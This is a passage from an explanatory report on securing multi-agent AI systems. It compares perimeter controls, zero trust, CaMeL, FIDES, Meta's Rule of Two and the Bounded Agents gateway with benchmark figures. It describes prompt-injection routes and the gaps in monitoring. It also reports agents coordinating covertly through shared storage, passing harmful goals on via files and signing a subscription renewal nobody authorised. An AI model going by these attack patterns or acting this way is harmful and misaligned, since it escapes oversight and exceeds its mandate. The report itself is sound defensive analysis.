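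Other changes concern the failures of May and June. OpenAI is writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. It is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be better at finding gaps in six months. Her argument applies most strongly to agents determined to get out. For agents that just use whatever they find, the Tampere results suggest that separation works well, since a private store ended the exchange completely.

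Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own storage unless it needs to share. Where sharing is intended, they suggest marking off separate areas and recording who wrote each entry. A company could then search the log for agents reading each other's work. The search should leave out cases like GPT-5-nano's, in which an agent looks up a name it used earlier and finds that another agent has replaced the value.

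Separation has to cover all storage that agents share, including storage not usually thought of as memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, and the agents saved those goals for later agents to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

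## What perimeter security checks and what it misses

Most companies that give agents accounts on shared platforms already have security controls. Many of these controls follow the perimeter model, which checks traffic at a boundary and trusts whatever has passed. Harmful communication between agents can go unstopped for two different reasons, which are often conflated. Some attacks succeed because a company did not apply a control that would have worked, while others depend on what a message means, which the usual controls do not examine.

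### What five common controls inspect

A firewall allows or blocks network connections based mainly on the addresses at each end and the type of traffic. In the outage story, the on-call agent and the remediation agent each connect to Slack, whose servers hold the message, and never directly to each other. The company's firewall therefore handles two encrypted connections to an approved service and cannot read the text in either unless the company has set it up to decrypt the traffic.

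An API gateway receives requests for one or more APIs. It checks the caller's token, the format of the request and how many requests the caller has sent recently. Slack runs these checks itself when an app posts a message. A company's own gateway checks only the requests that the company routes through it.

Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles, such as "incident responder", and assigns those roles to accounts. In static RBAC, those permissions stay the same until an administrator changes them, so an account has the same access whether or not there is an outage.

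Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing text and files for sensitive data. Traditional DLP searches for patterns, such as a sixteen-digit card number or the usual format of an access key.

Endpoint monitoring records which programs start on a laptop or server, which files they open and which connections they make. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that many agents run in containers (isolated environments created for one job) and that a sensor on the host machine may record only that a container has started. A sensor inside the container would record more, including the agent's connection to Slack, but not the reason for it.

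### How zero trust changed the perimeter model

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US government's main guide to the subject, explains that an attacker who gets past a security boundary can move freely between the systems inside. The boundary also does not protect remote workers and cloud services, which are outside it.

"Zero Trust Architecture" (Rose et al.) compares the perimeter model to an airport. Everyone goes through one security checkpoint, and then passengers, staff and crew mix in the boarding area, all with the same level of trust. The paper calls such an area an "implicit trust zone". The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have already passed it, so a safer design moves the checks closer to what they protect and makes the zone as small as possible.

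Zero trust is the name for designs that do this. One component decides whether to grant a request, and another opens or closes the connection. Four of the principles matter most for agents:

- "Network location alone does not imply trust", so a request from inside the company has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
- Permission to use one resource does not bring permission to use another, and each grant should allow only what the task needs.
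- The decision depends on current information, which can include the account, the state of the device, the time and any departure from usual behaviour.
- Monitoring continues after access begins, and the company can make the requester prove its identity again.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) describes a similar check of the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the resource.

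Rose and colleagues apply the principles to people, applications and other non-human entities, so the principles do not exclude agents. A company that followed them would not trust the on-call agent just because it runs on the company's own network.

The principles help less with what happens inside an agent. Text from a user, a colleague and a stranger's log entry may each pass a separate check and then mix in one prompt. Moving the checks closer to the company's data does not separate them again. Rose and colleagues also limit the principles to work within an organisation or with its partners, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on the general public. The public includes a stranger who opens an issue in a public repository, even if the company's agent reads that issue.

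### The argument that these controls are not enough

The case against the common controls goes roughly like this:

1. They judge a request by its origin, the identity behind it, its destination, its form and its resemblance to known threats.
2. A harmful message from one agent to another can be acceptable on all of these counts.
3. A control lets a message through if everything it checks is acceptable.
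4. These controls can therefore let through a harmful message between agents.

The table shows whether the argument holds for the earlier example, in which a misleading log line leads the on-call agent to post a request for a patch that also removes a login check.

| Control | Question | Answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Is this a connection to an approved service? | Yes | What the message asks for |
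| API gateway | Are the token and format valid, and is the caller within its limits? | Yes | Whether the log line was accurate |
| RBAC | May this account post in this channel? | Yes | Whether it should ask for this change |
| DLP | Does the text contain recognisable sensitive data? | No | Whether the patch would expose data later |
| Endpoint monitoring | Are the agent's programs doing anything unusual? | No | Why the model wrote the request |
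| Zero trust check | May this account, on this machine in its current state, use Slack now? | Yes | Whether removing the login check belongs in the repair |

The first premise is accurate for the usual versions of these tools, although zero trust is a partial exception because it also checks behaviour. A behaviour check would help if the on-call agent posted five hundred messages, but it does not help here because this agent normally asks for patches during outages. The premise does not cover some newer filters that use a model to interpret the request in a text, and those filters also make mistakes.

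The table supports the second premise only with an invented message, but real demonstrations also support it. When Invariant Labs planted text in a GitHub issue, an agent leaked private data through requests that GitHub accepted, using a valid token. The third premise is true almost by definition.

The argument is sound, but it concerns only a single message, which does no harm until the remediation agent writes the patch and the engineer approves it. A company could require a security specialist to approve any change to the files that handle logins. That rule would probably stop this patch. Applying it requires only a list of file names, with no judgement about what the on-call agent meant. An attack has to get past every check on its route, so the company can still prevent the harm even if one control fails to recognise a harmful message.

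### A valid payment that nobody authorised

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, describes a case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job.

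OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and with conventional software. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else. Conventional software would stop because renewals are outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and go ahead. For OpenAI, the question is whether the renewal is "part of the task it was given", which a spending limit cannot determine.

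A fixed rule could still have stopped the renewal. If the payment system accepted only payments that matched an invoice someone had already approved, it would have refused this one regardless of what the agent was trying to do. But the company has to think of such rules in advance. That takes less foresight with a conventional invoice program, which does only what a programmer wrote. An agent may try anything its tools allow, so the company will not think of every limit it needs.

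### Permitted steps that do harm together

Most of the checks in the table apply to one request at a time, so they would miss the leak in Alice's case, where an agent is allowed to read a supplier contract and to post a summary of it in a channel that the supplier can read.

OpenAI describes the general risk pattern as access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send something outside. Requiring approval before an agent sends a message helps only partly, because the agent has already read the data by then and may have another permitted way to pass it on.

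Ordinary software can check the two steps together if the company can specify the combination in advance. For example, it could block an agent that has opened a confidential document from posting in any channel with outside members.

OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as separately. This could take a lot of work, since an agent with 20 tools has 380 possible sequences of two different tools and 6,840 of three. Testing is easier if the company groups the tools by what they do, such as reading private data, reading outsiders' text or sending something out. Only a few combinations of those groups are dangerous, and the company can assign each new tool to one or more of the groups.

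The Coalition for Secure AI describes a version that is harder to detect, in which an attacker splits an action the company would refuse into many harmless-looking requests, perhaps to several agents. It calls this a form of salami attack, named after thefts that take many slices too small to notice. It says a monitor would have to piece together the intent behind requests made to different agents and tools at different times, which existing monitoring cannot do.

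If every request carried an identifier for the original task, a company could gather all the requests for that task in one place. Recognising what the requests accomplish together is harder, at least when no rule covers the combination. This problem may also arise without an attacker, since planning agents are designed to split a job into parts, and each worker agent may see only its own part.

### Disclosure by paraphrase

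Suppose a confidential document states that a company will close its Leeds office in March. A data loss prevention (DLP) filter might block the document itself or a message that copies a sentence from it. It would probably not block a message in which an agent advises a colleague against signing a new lease in Leeds, which gives away most of the secret without repeating the document's text.

The Coalition for Secure AI calls this the "semantic mosaic effect". The term also covers facts that an agent works out from several sources, none of which is secret. For example, an agent with access to everyone's calendar might notice that the finance director has met a merger lawyer every day this week. Any employee is allowed to see those entries, but the company would not want the agent to announce that a merger may be coming. Access controls restrict who can read a document, but they have no setting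 for conclusions drawn from several documents.

The coalition says that no existing architecture can reliably detect this kind of data loss. It offers no test results, and the claim depends heavily on what "reliably" means. A filter built on a language model would presumably catch many paraphrases that a pattern search misses. But the filter would need information about what is secret, and it would sometimes block innocent advice about leases.

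Data loss prevention (DLP) has never been very good at stopping employees from paraphrasing secrets either. But an employee who knows about the Leeds closure usually knows that it is confidential. An agent may lack that context, and it may read far more documents and answer far more people than an employee does.

Narrower reading permissions would completely prevent the leak of the Leeds document, because the agent cannot paraphrase a document it is unable to open. The company would not have to catch every outgoing paraphrase of it. Narrower permissions are less useful for the calendars, which the agent may need to arrange meetings.

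### Whether older tools are out of date

The Coalition for Secure AI argues that older tools, such as static RBAC, long-lived tokens, pattern-based DLP and endpoint detection, still rely on the assumption that people are doing the work. Agents now delegate tasks to each other in ordinary language, which the coalition says these tools were not designed to handle. Companies still need audit records, separation of duties, minimal permissions and protection for their data.

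The coalition's claim is stronger for some tools than for others. Rose and colleagues recommended dynamic policies and session-by-session access for zero trust in 2020, so the criticism of static roles and long-lived tokens applies to companies that are behind on existing advice. The blind spot in endpoint detection comes partly from where the sensor is, and the coalition's own remedy includes monitoring inside the container. Its case against pattern-based DLP is stronger, because no list of patterns will cover every way of hinting at a secret.

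The coalition also argues that even a short-lived token with narrow scopes is not enough for an agent, because nobody can predict the sequence of actions it will take. This is the problem of combined steps again, and a company that follows zero trust carefully could still have it.

The coalition calls the older controls "necessary and foundational" but insufficient, and does not recommend dropping them. It proposes extending zero trust with a checkpoint that evaluates the intent of a request between agents before letting it through. Because the coalition considers judging intent an unsolved problem, its proposal describes what the checkpoint should do more than how to build it.

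### How much security frameworks cover

Companies often choose their controls from published frameworks of security advice. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how well 16 of these frameworks cover systems with several agents. A generative AI model used an 86-chapter technical description of such systems to propose about 1,700 possible threats, which a specialist in AI agents reviewed for plausibility and accuracy. The researchers organised the risks into 193 items in nine categories.

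They then scored each framework on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. An item counts as covered if it scores at least 2. The table shows six of the 16 frameworks.

| Framework | Items covered |
|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% |
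| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% |
| Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines | 6.2% |

Even the leading framework had a direct and specific remedy for only 28 of the 193 items (14.5%), so most of its coverage is indirect. Five items scored 1 in every framework.

The paper's summary states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but that cannot be right under the paper's definition of coverage. Overall coverage is a weighted average of coverage in the nine categories, so a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover at least that share of at least one category.

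The two weakest categories were unpredictable model behaviour (average score 1.231) and data leakage (1.340). The leakage score does not clearly support the coalition's point about paraphrase, because the gaps that Nguyen and colleagues name there include graphics processor memory and patterns in network traffic. Their comments on the Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk are more relevant. The guide assumes that administrators set access rules explicitly and does not cover permission that emerges from a conversation between agents.

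The percentages count every threat equally, whether it is a rare attack on a planning algorithm or an everyday prompt injection, so they don't measure shares of real attacks. Nguyen and colleagues describe their threats as plausible but not necessarily confirmed. Some low scores only reflect a framework's purpose. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, for example, are mainly an ethics worksheet. A high score also doesn't show that the advice works or that anyone follows it. The study is reasonable evidence that published advice has gaps and is often general, but it provides little evidence of how often a company that followed the advice would suffer an attack.

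### Treating an agent as an API client

*Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One* (Kaithapuram, 2026) takes the opposing view that agents need no special theory of security. An agent that uses a platform is an API client, a program that sends requests to an API, and companies have been restricting API clients for years. Agents with valid credentials can overwhelm an API, send the same request twice or reach data they do not need, and developers can limit all three with API controls.

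The software security company Endor Labs applies this idea to its own command-line tool. An agent can use the tool with a delegated, read-only token that lasts an hour. The tool has commands to create, update and delete things, but the service rejects them. The rejection does not depend on the model's judgement, so it works equally well whether the agent has misunderstood its task or someone has manipulated it.

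The objection is right about excessive traffic, repeated requests and unnecessary access. It is less convincing when the harmful action uses a permission the agent needs for its job. The on-call agent must post messages to do its job, and no limit on operations will separate its good requests from its bad ones. A read-only token also covers only one platform. An agent could use it to read something there, then post it on another platform with a different token.

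Agents also differ from other API clients in how they use excess permissions. A payroll program with an overly broad token still makes the same few calls every month, but an agent with that token might use any permission it grants. This is a reason to give agents tighter limits than other API clients.

### Known controls and questions of meaning

Much of what companies and researchers have reported about agents involves well-known mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, ranks companies by how well they manage agents' identities and permissions. At the lowest level, agents share keys and have broad, long-lived permissions. The agents that turned OpenAI's package store into a message board similarly shared a credential.

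One way to sort the gaps is to ask whether, before the harm occurred, the company had enough information to write a fixed rule that would have stopped it without blocking much legitimate work. If so, the company failed to apply a known control. If not, the gap concerns meaning or intent.

| What went wrong | Known control | What it leaves open | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent published data from private repositories | A token for one repository | Bad decisions within that repository | Control not applied |
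| Agents exchanged messages through a package store | Separate credentials and storage, with outbound limits | Agents that need to share and mislead each other | Control not applied |
| Thieves used tokens stolen from an AI product | Tokens that work only from approved addresses | Misuse by the rightful holder | Control not applied |
| An agent renewed a subscription without authority | Payment only against approved invoices | Commitments that nobody foresaw | Mixed |
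| An agent read a secret and posted it to outsiders | A rule against that combination | Combinations that nobody foresaw | Mixed |
| An agent asked for a patch that removes a login check | Specialist review of login code | Whether a change belongs in the repair | Mostly meaning |
| An agent hinted at a secret it had worked out | Narrower reading permissions | Conclusions from material it needs | Meaning |

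Nearly all the incidents with known victims happened because known controls were not applied. Storing tokens separately and tightening outbound limits, for example, would probably have prevented the token thefts and the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence that perimeter security misses problems in what messages mean comes mostly from demonstrations and from invented cases like the lease in Leeds.

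That difference may partly reflect what people can notice. A stolen token eventually gives someone else access to a company's data, and investigators can trace it. A badly judged patch or a paraphrased secret looks like ordinary work in every log, so there could be many more of these than have been reported.

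## Limits enforced outside the model

A model that obeys a planted instruction can do no damage by itself, because other software has to carry out the action it requests. A company can therefore program the harness around an agent, or a gateway in front of a platform, to refuse a forbidden action regardless of why the model requested it. Engineers call such a limit deterministic if the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same decision.

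Limits on single actions are not enough, because the on-call agent's good and bad requests are both Slack messages from the same account. More ambitious designs also track where an agent's information came from or what the agent has already done.

### Labels that follow information

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of content and uses the labels to decide what an agent may do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, links the approach to security research from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in four steps:

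1. Each tool labels the content it returns. The label records whether the source is trusted and who may read the content. A web search, for example, returns untrusted, public content.
2. When software combines content, it also combines the labels. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.
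3. The model's reply gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because the software cannot tell which parts influenced the reply.
4. Before running a tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

One basic policy allows consequential actions, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. Another allows an agent to send information only if every recipient is authorized to read it. The second policy stops the agent from sending confidential information to an attacker, but it does not stop the model from following the attacker's instructions.

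Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. Once the agent has read it, the whole prompt counts as untrusted, so the harness blocks any forwarding, but it also blocks the summary to the manager. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, are designed to keep this protection while blocking fewer legitimate actions.

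### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate, quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.

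For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 p.m. The privileged model would write a plan to read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. Someone who posts in the channel cannot add a step to this plan, because the privileged model never reads the post.

The post could still lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter records that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block the message. It would also block the message if the address really were Bob's. To avoid blocking legitimate messages this way, the company would have to let the agent look up addresses in a trusted source, such as a staff directory.

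Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broader objection that designs like CaMeL depend on specifying in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate. That remains an open problem for general-purpose agents, whose users can ask for almost anything. The objection appears in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which adapts the AI company Perplexity's response to a NIST request for information.

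### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, hides less from the planning model. It replaces content with a variable name only if adding the content would make the prompt's label stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the next step depends on those contents, a quarantined model can return information about them in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES stores the emails as variables, and the quarantined model returns only a yes or no on whether they contain a request. If they do, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email can influence the plan only through the yes or no, but it could still put a false meeting in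 the calendar.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. These counts exclude attacks that only altered the text an agent produced, so a planted email could still have led to a misleading summary.

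The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES had a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent with the same checks. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about how it compares with an agent without checks. In that comparison, the average completion rate across the four settings falls from 84% to 50%.

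Some of that loss came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would presumably do better. But many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 5% of the office tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Much of the work on a shared platform is probably like this, because people use tickets and chat messages to tell others what to do.

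### Labels that are late, too broad or wrong

CaMeL checks its policies while a plan is running, so an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. For example, a company might require its incident response team to approve any action that cuts a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan for such rules before it starts. Their software converts the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through them. The rule might look like this, where AG means "at every point on every path":

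AG(isolated → approved)

If a path through the plan breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and can try to repair the plan. The method only approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It works only because CaMeL's form of Python leaves out features that are hard to analyse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security.

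Labels can also pile up from content that had no effect on the action, a problem called "label creep". *Sightline* (2026) reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced each tool call. On AgentDojo, its method removed significantly more of these unnecessary labels than six of the seven alternatives, and no attack got past a policy that blocked untrusted influence. However, a wrong estimate could remove a label that the policy needed.

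A label can also be wrong from the start. A company might reasonably trust logs from its own servers, even though a stranger may have chosen a file name that appears in them. The misleading log line in the outage example would then pass every check. If the company labelled all logs as untrusted, the on-call agent could read them but not act on them.

Even a correct label may disappear when an agent posts to a platform. Slack stores the on-call agent's text and account, but has no field showing that the request depended on an untrusted log line. The remediation agent would receive what looked like a message from a trusted colleague. *SafeFlow* (2026) addresses this by combining records of messages, plans and tool calls from several agents to reconstruct how information travelled. Its final rules are deterministic, but a language model does some of the reconstruction, so the same events can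 lead to different decisions from run to run.

Labels also don't track what an agent reveals through its choices. If an agent posts a public notice only when a confidential report contains bad news, readers can infer the bad news from the notice, even if its wording is harmless. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because blocking every such clue would stop the agent from doing almost anything in public after reading a secret.

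These designs may be hardest to use on code-hosting platforms. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that researchers have not tested them in software repositories, where the documentation often contains commands that a coding agent should run.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to restrict which abilities one agent may combine. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect a secret and send it out.

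Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, allows an agent at most two of three abilities at once: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and either communicating externally or changing data or settings. An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

| Agent in the outage story | Untrusted content | Private data | Communication or changes |
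|---|---|---|---|
| On-call agent | Possibly, in log lines | Production logs and internal documents | Posts messages and creates channels |
| Remediation agent | Possibly, in outside code contributions | The company's code | Opens pull requests |
| Search agent | Possibly, in shared documents | Documents, chats and transcripts | Posts messages and adds people |

On a strict reading, all three agents may need supervision. The human engineer must approve the code change before it takes effect, but nobody approves the messages. The company could give the on-call agent only error codes and counts, with no free text from the logs, though this would make some faults harder to diagnose. It could also have a person approve each message, but then the agents could do little while everyone was asleep.

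The rule is easy to misapply to a group of agents. Suppose one agent reads customers' tickets and private records but can post only in an internal channel. A second agent reads that channel and can email customers. If the company treats its own channel as trusted, neither agent has all three abilities. But the first agent's posts can carry text that a customer planted in a ticket to the second agent, so together they can leak the records.

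An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. For example, an outsider's comment could lead an agent that maintains public documentation to delete half the pages, even if the agent has no access to private data.

### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that judges each action partly by what agents have already done in the same session. It allows an action only if all six of these conditions hold:

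1. **Identity:** the agent is a known member of the delegation chain.
2. **Scope:** the action is within the agent's permissions and budgets, and does not form a forbidden combination with an earlier action.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. **Approval:** an action with a high impact score has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
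5. **Evidence:** the gateway can record the action. If the log is unavailable, nothing happens.
6. **Intent:** the action fits a description of the task that someone fixed before the session began.

Each set of permissions has four parts: resources (*R*), types of action (*A*), classes of data (*D*) and forbidden combinations (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their permissions like this:

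(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The receiving agent gets only the permissions that both sets contain and every prohibition that either set contains. Delegation can therefore never add a permission or remove a prohibition.

The rule on combined actions addresses leaks that combine individually permitted steps. If the list forbids combining "read confidential data" with "send outside", an agent may do either, but the gateway refuses whichever it tries second. Muruaga proves that if every harmful outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, no permitted sequence of actions can produce a harmful outcome, because the gateway would refuse the action that completes the pair.

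A gateway rule that bars an agent from both reading a confidential file and sending an outside email applies even when the email comes first, though that order leaks nothing. An agent can also get around this rule by copying a secret into another file before sending it, so the gateway has additional rules for longer sequences of actions.

### How Bounded Agents performed

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances, which measure several different things:

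| Test | Instances | Result with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 544 | No attacks succeeded |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 510 | 60.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | 15% of attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, with an attack inserted | 609 | 3.0% of attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, usefulness | 949 | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Delegation chains | 99 | All decisions were as expected |
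| Muruaga's own attacks and controls | 43 | 23 of 24 attacks blocked |

The two AgentDojo sets overlap, so there are fewer than 3,154 separate cases. Most of the direct-harm attacks survived because each needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take.

In the 609 AgentDojo runs, Muruaga's software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulated a successful attack on the model, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists attacks. With the gateway, no attempts to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the setting and the kind of attack. The gateway also reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of attacks that manipulated records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

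Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Twelve created calendar events, two changed scheduled payments and four deleted files. The deletions succeeded because the list of forbidden pairs did not include reading and then deleting. In the other 14 cases, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, so the gateway could not tell them apart. This looks like a core limitation of any rule based on types of action, although Muruaga does not consider it one. It would be easy to forbid deleting after reading, but no similar ban would separate a real calendar entry from a false one.

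The loss of 8.6 points applies when a simulated person approves the actions that need approval. If the gateway refuses them all, the loss is 13.9 points. With approvals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 76% of tasks instead of 84%. Completion did not fall on travel tasks, but it fell by 13 points on Slack tasks. More than half of the cases were office tasks, so a company whose agents work mainly in chat might see a larger drop than the average.

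Blocking all data theft is a good result, but Muruaga wrote the lists of forbidden combinations for the same settings used in the tests. Removing one pair from the list for InjecAgent raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. In a smaller comparison, an existing tool called Progent also blocked every attack and completed slightly more tasks, so the results do not show that passing these tests requires a rule on combined actions.

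### What the guarantees assume

Muruaga's proof assumes that the list of forbidden combinations is complete and does not change during a session. The gateway must also check actions one at a time, or two agents could each complete half of a forbidden pair at the same moment. Attackers must not be able to tamper with the gateway, the identity system or the log, and agents must have no route to the platform that bypasses the gateway.

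For communication through platforms, the gateway's most important limitation is that it keeps a record of only one session. It blocked 23 of the 24 attacks that Muruaga designed, but missed one in which an agent read data in one session and sent it out in another. Agents on a platform often move data between sessions this way without any attacker. For example, one agent might read a confidential file and write a ticket, and the next day another agent might start a new session, read the ticket and email a customer. To detect this, the gateway would need a lasting record that connected the ticket to the file, which Muruaga leaves to future work.

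Muruaga, an independent researcher, discloses being a founding member of the AIUC Consortium, which has a security standard for agents, and a contributor to OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance. Muruaga cites all three and argues that their publications identify threats without specifying how to enforce limits. These ties do not obviously favour the results. A greater concern is that Muruaga alone designed the system, configured it and invented the adaptive attacks, although the code and data are public for others to check.

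### What platform operators can do

A company that runs a platform can add information that individual agents lack. The most basic step is to mark content that an agent wrote. The platform should fill in this mark as a separate field, since anyone can type "written by a person" in a message. Text that an employee copies from an agent would still be unmarked, and agents that post with an employee's user token would need a separate mark. A mark also does not show whether the content is true.

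Provenance goes further by recording what the content was based on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, illustrates the need with AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. A record showing that an agent had created the file with no source might have ended the search sooner.

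Operators can also keep each task's storage separate, which stopped the exchange between agents in the Tampere experiment. When an agent serves several people, operators can keep its working context for each person separate too. The Australian report cites a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests on summarising meetings, even with explicit instructions to protect privacy. If an agent doesn't need to understand the private values it handles, it can work with placeholders, and other software then fills in only the values that the recipient may see. This works for a customer number, but not for a complaint that the agent has to interpret.

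Limits on messages, contacts and the number of running agents can slow an attack and contain the damage. The operator has to set them with busy periods in mind, because a real outage also produces a burst of messages. A limit based on normal traffic could block the on-call agent's messages during an outage.

Finally, a platform can link each action to the request that caused it. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices. One invoice email contains a request for a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the service had also received the user's original request and its read-only limit, it could have refused the payment.

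The link has to reflect current permissions. In an example from the Australian report, a buyer lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a several-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again immediately before the purchase would have prevented this.

### Three sets of recommendations

| | Li and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* |
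|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Organised by | Type of defence | Part of the agent's software | Who governs the agents |
| Main recommendation | At least one layer of fixed rules that does not rely on a model | Fixed rules combined with filters and trained resistance | Controls suited to how much authority the organisations share |
| Coverage of communication between agents | Mostly open problems | Brief | Detailed |

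All three recommend several layers of defence, with some limits outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum puts more weight on usefulness and warns that fixed rules alone may not strike the right balance. Li and colleagues consider lists of permitted tools and human confirmation the most mature defences, and recommend combining roles with limits on the total risk an agent may take. Perplexity sells agents and the Forum represents companies that develop them, so both have reason to prefer controls that leave agents useful.

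The Australian report is the most helpful for shared platforms because it identifies who can apply each control. A company that runs every agent can impose separate storage and a common log. Companies that share a platform have to agree on these controls and on the meaning of words such as "authorise". On the open internet, a company should assume that an unknown agent may be hostile. The report also warns that companies can misjudge their situation, since a system built for human customers changes when a customer sends an agent.

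These documents are better evidence of what specialists recommend than of how well it works.

### Approval fatigue

When fixed rules don't settle a decision, most of these designs refer it to a person. This works poorly if the person receives too many requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some approval steps may create an "illusion of oversight", because users click through them without reading.

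Filters that flag suspicious text can add to reviewers' workload. Li and colleagues explain that when attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the filter is accurate. Suppose one text in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless texts. In a million texts, it would flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless texts, so roughly 99% of the alarms would be false.

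The Australian report recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when requests exceed it. It also suggests planting known errors among the requests to measure how many of them reviewers catch. Li and colleagues propose asking for approval only when an action's estimated risk exceeds a level the user has chosen. That would reduce the number of requests, but a harmful action could skip approval if its risk were underestimated. For example, a patch that removes a login check may look routine.

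### Authorising the intent of a request

Software can enforce a limit only after the user's request has been translated into terms the software can check. In CaMeL, the privileged model does this by writing the plan. If the model misreads the request, the interpreter will enforce the wrong plan. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes misread a user's intentions even when all the data is trustworthy.

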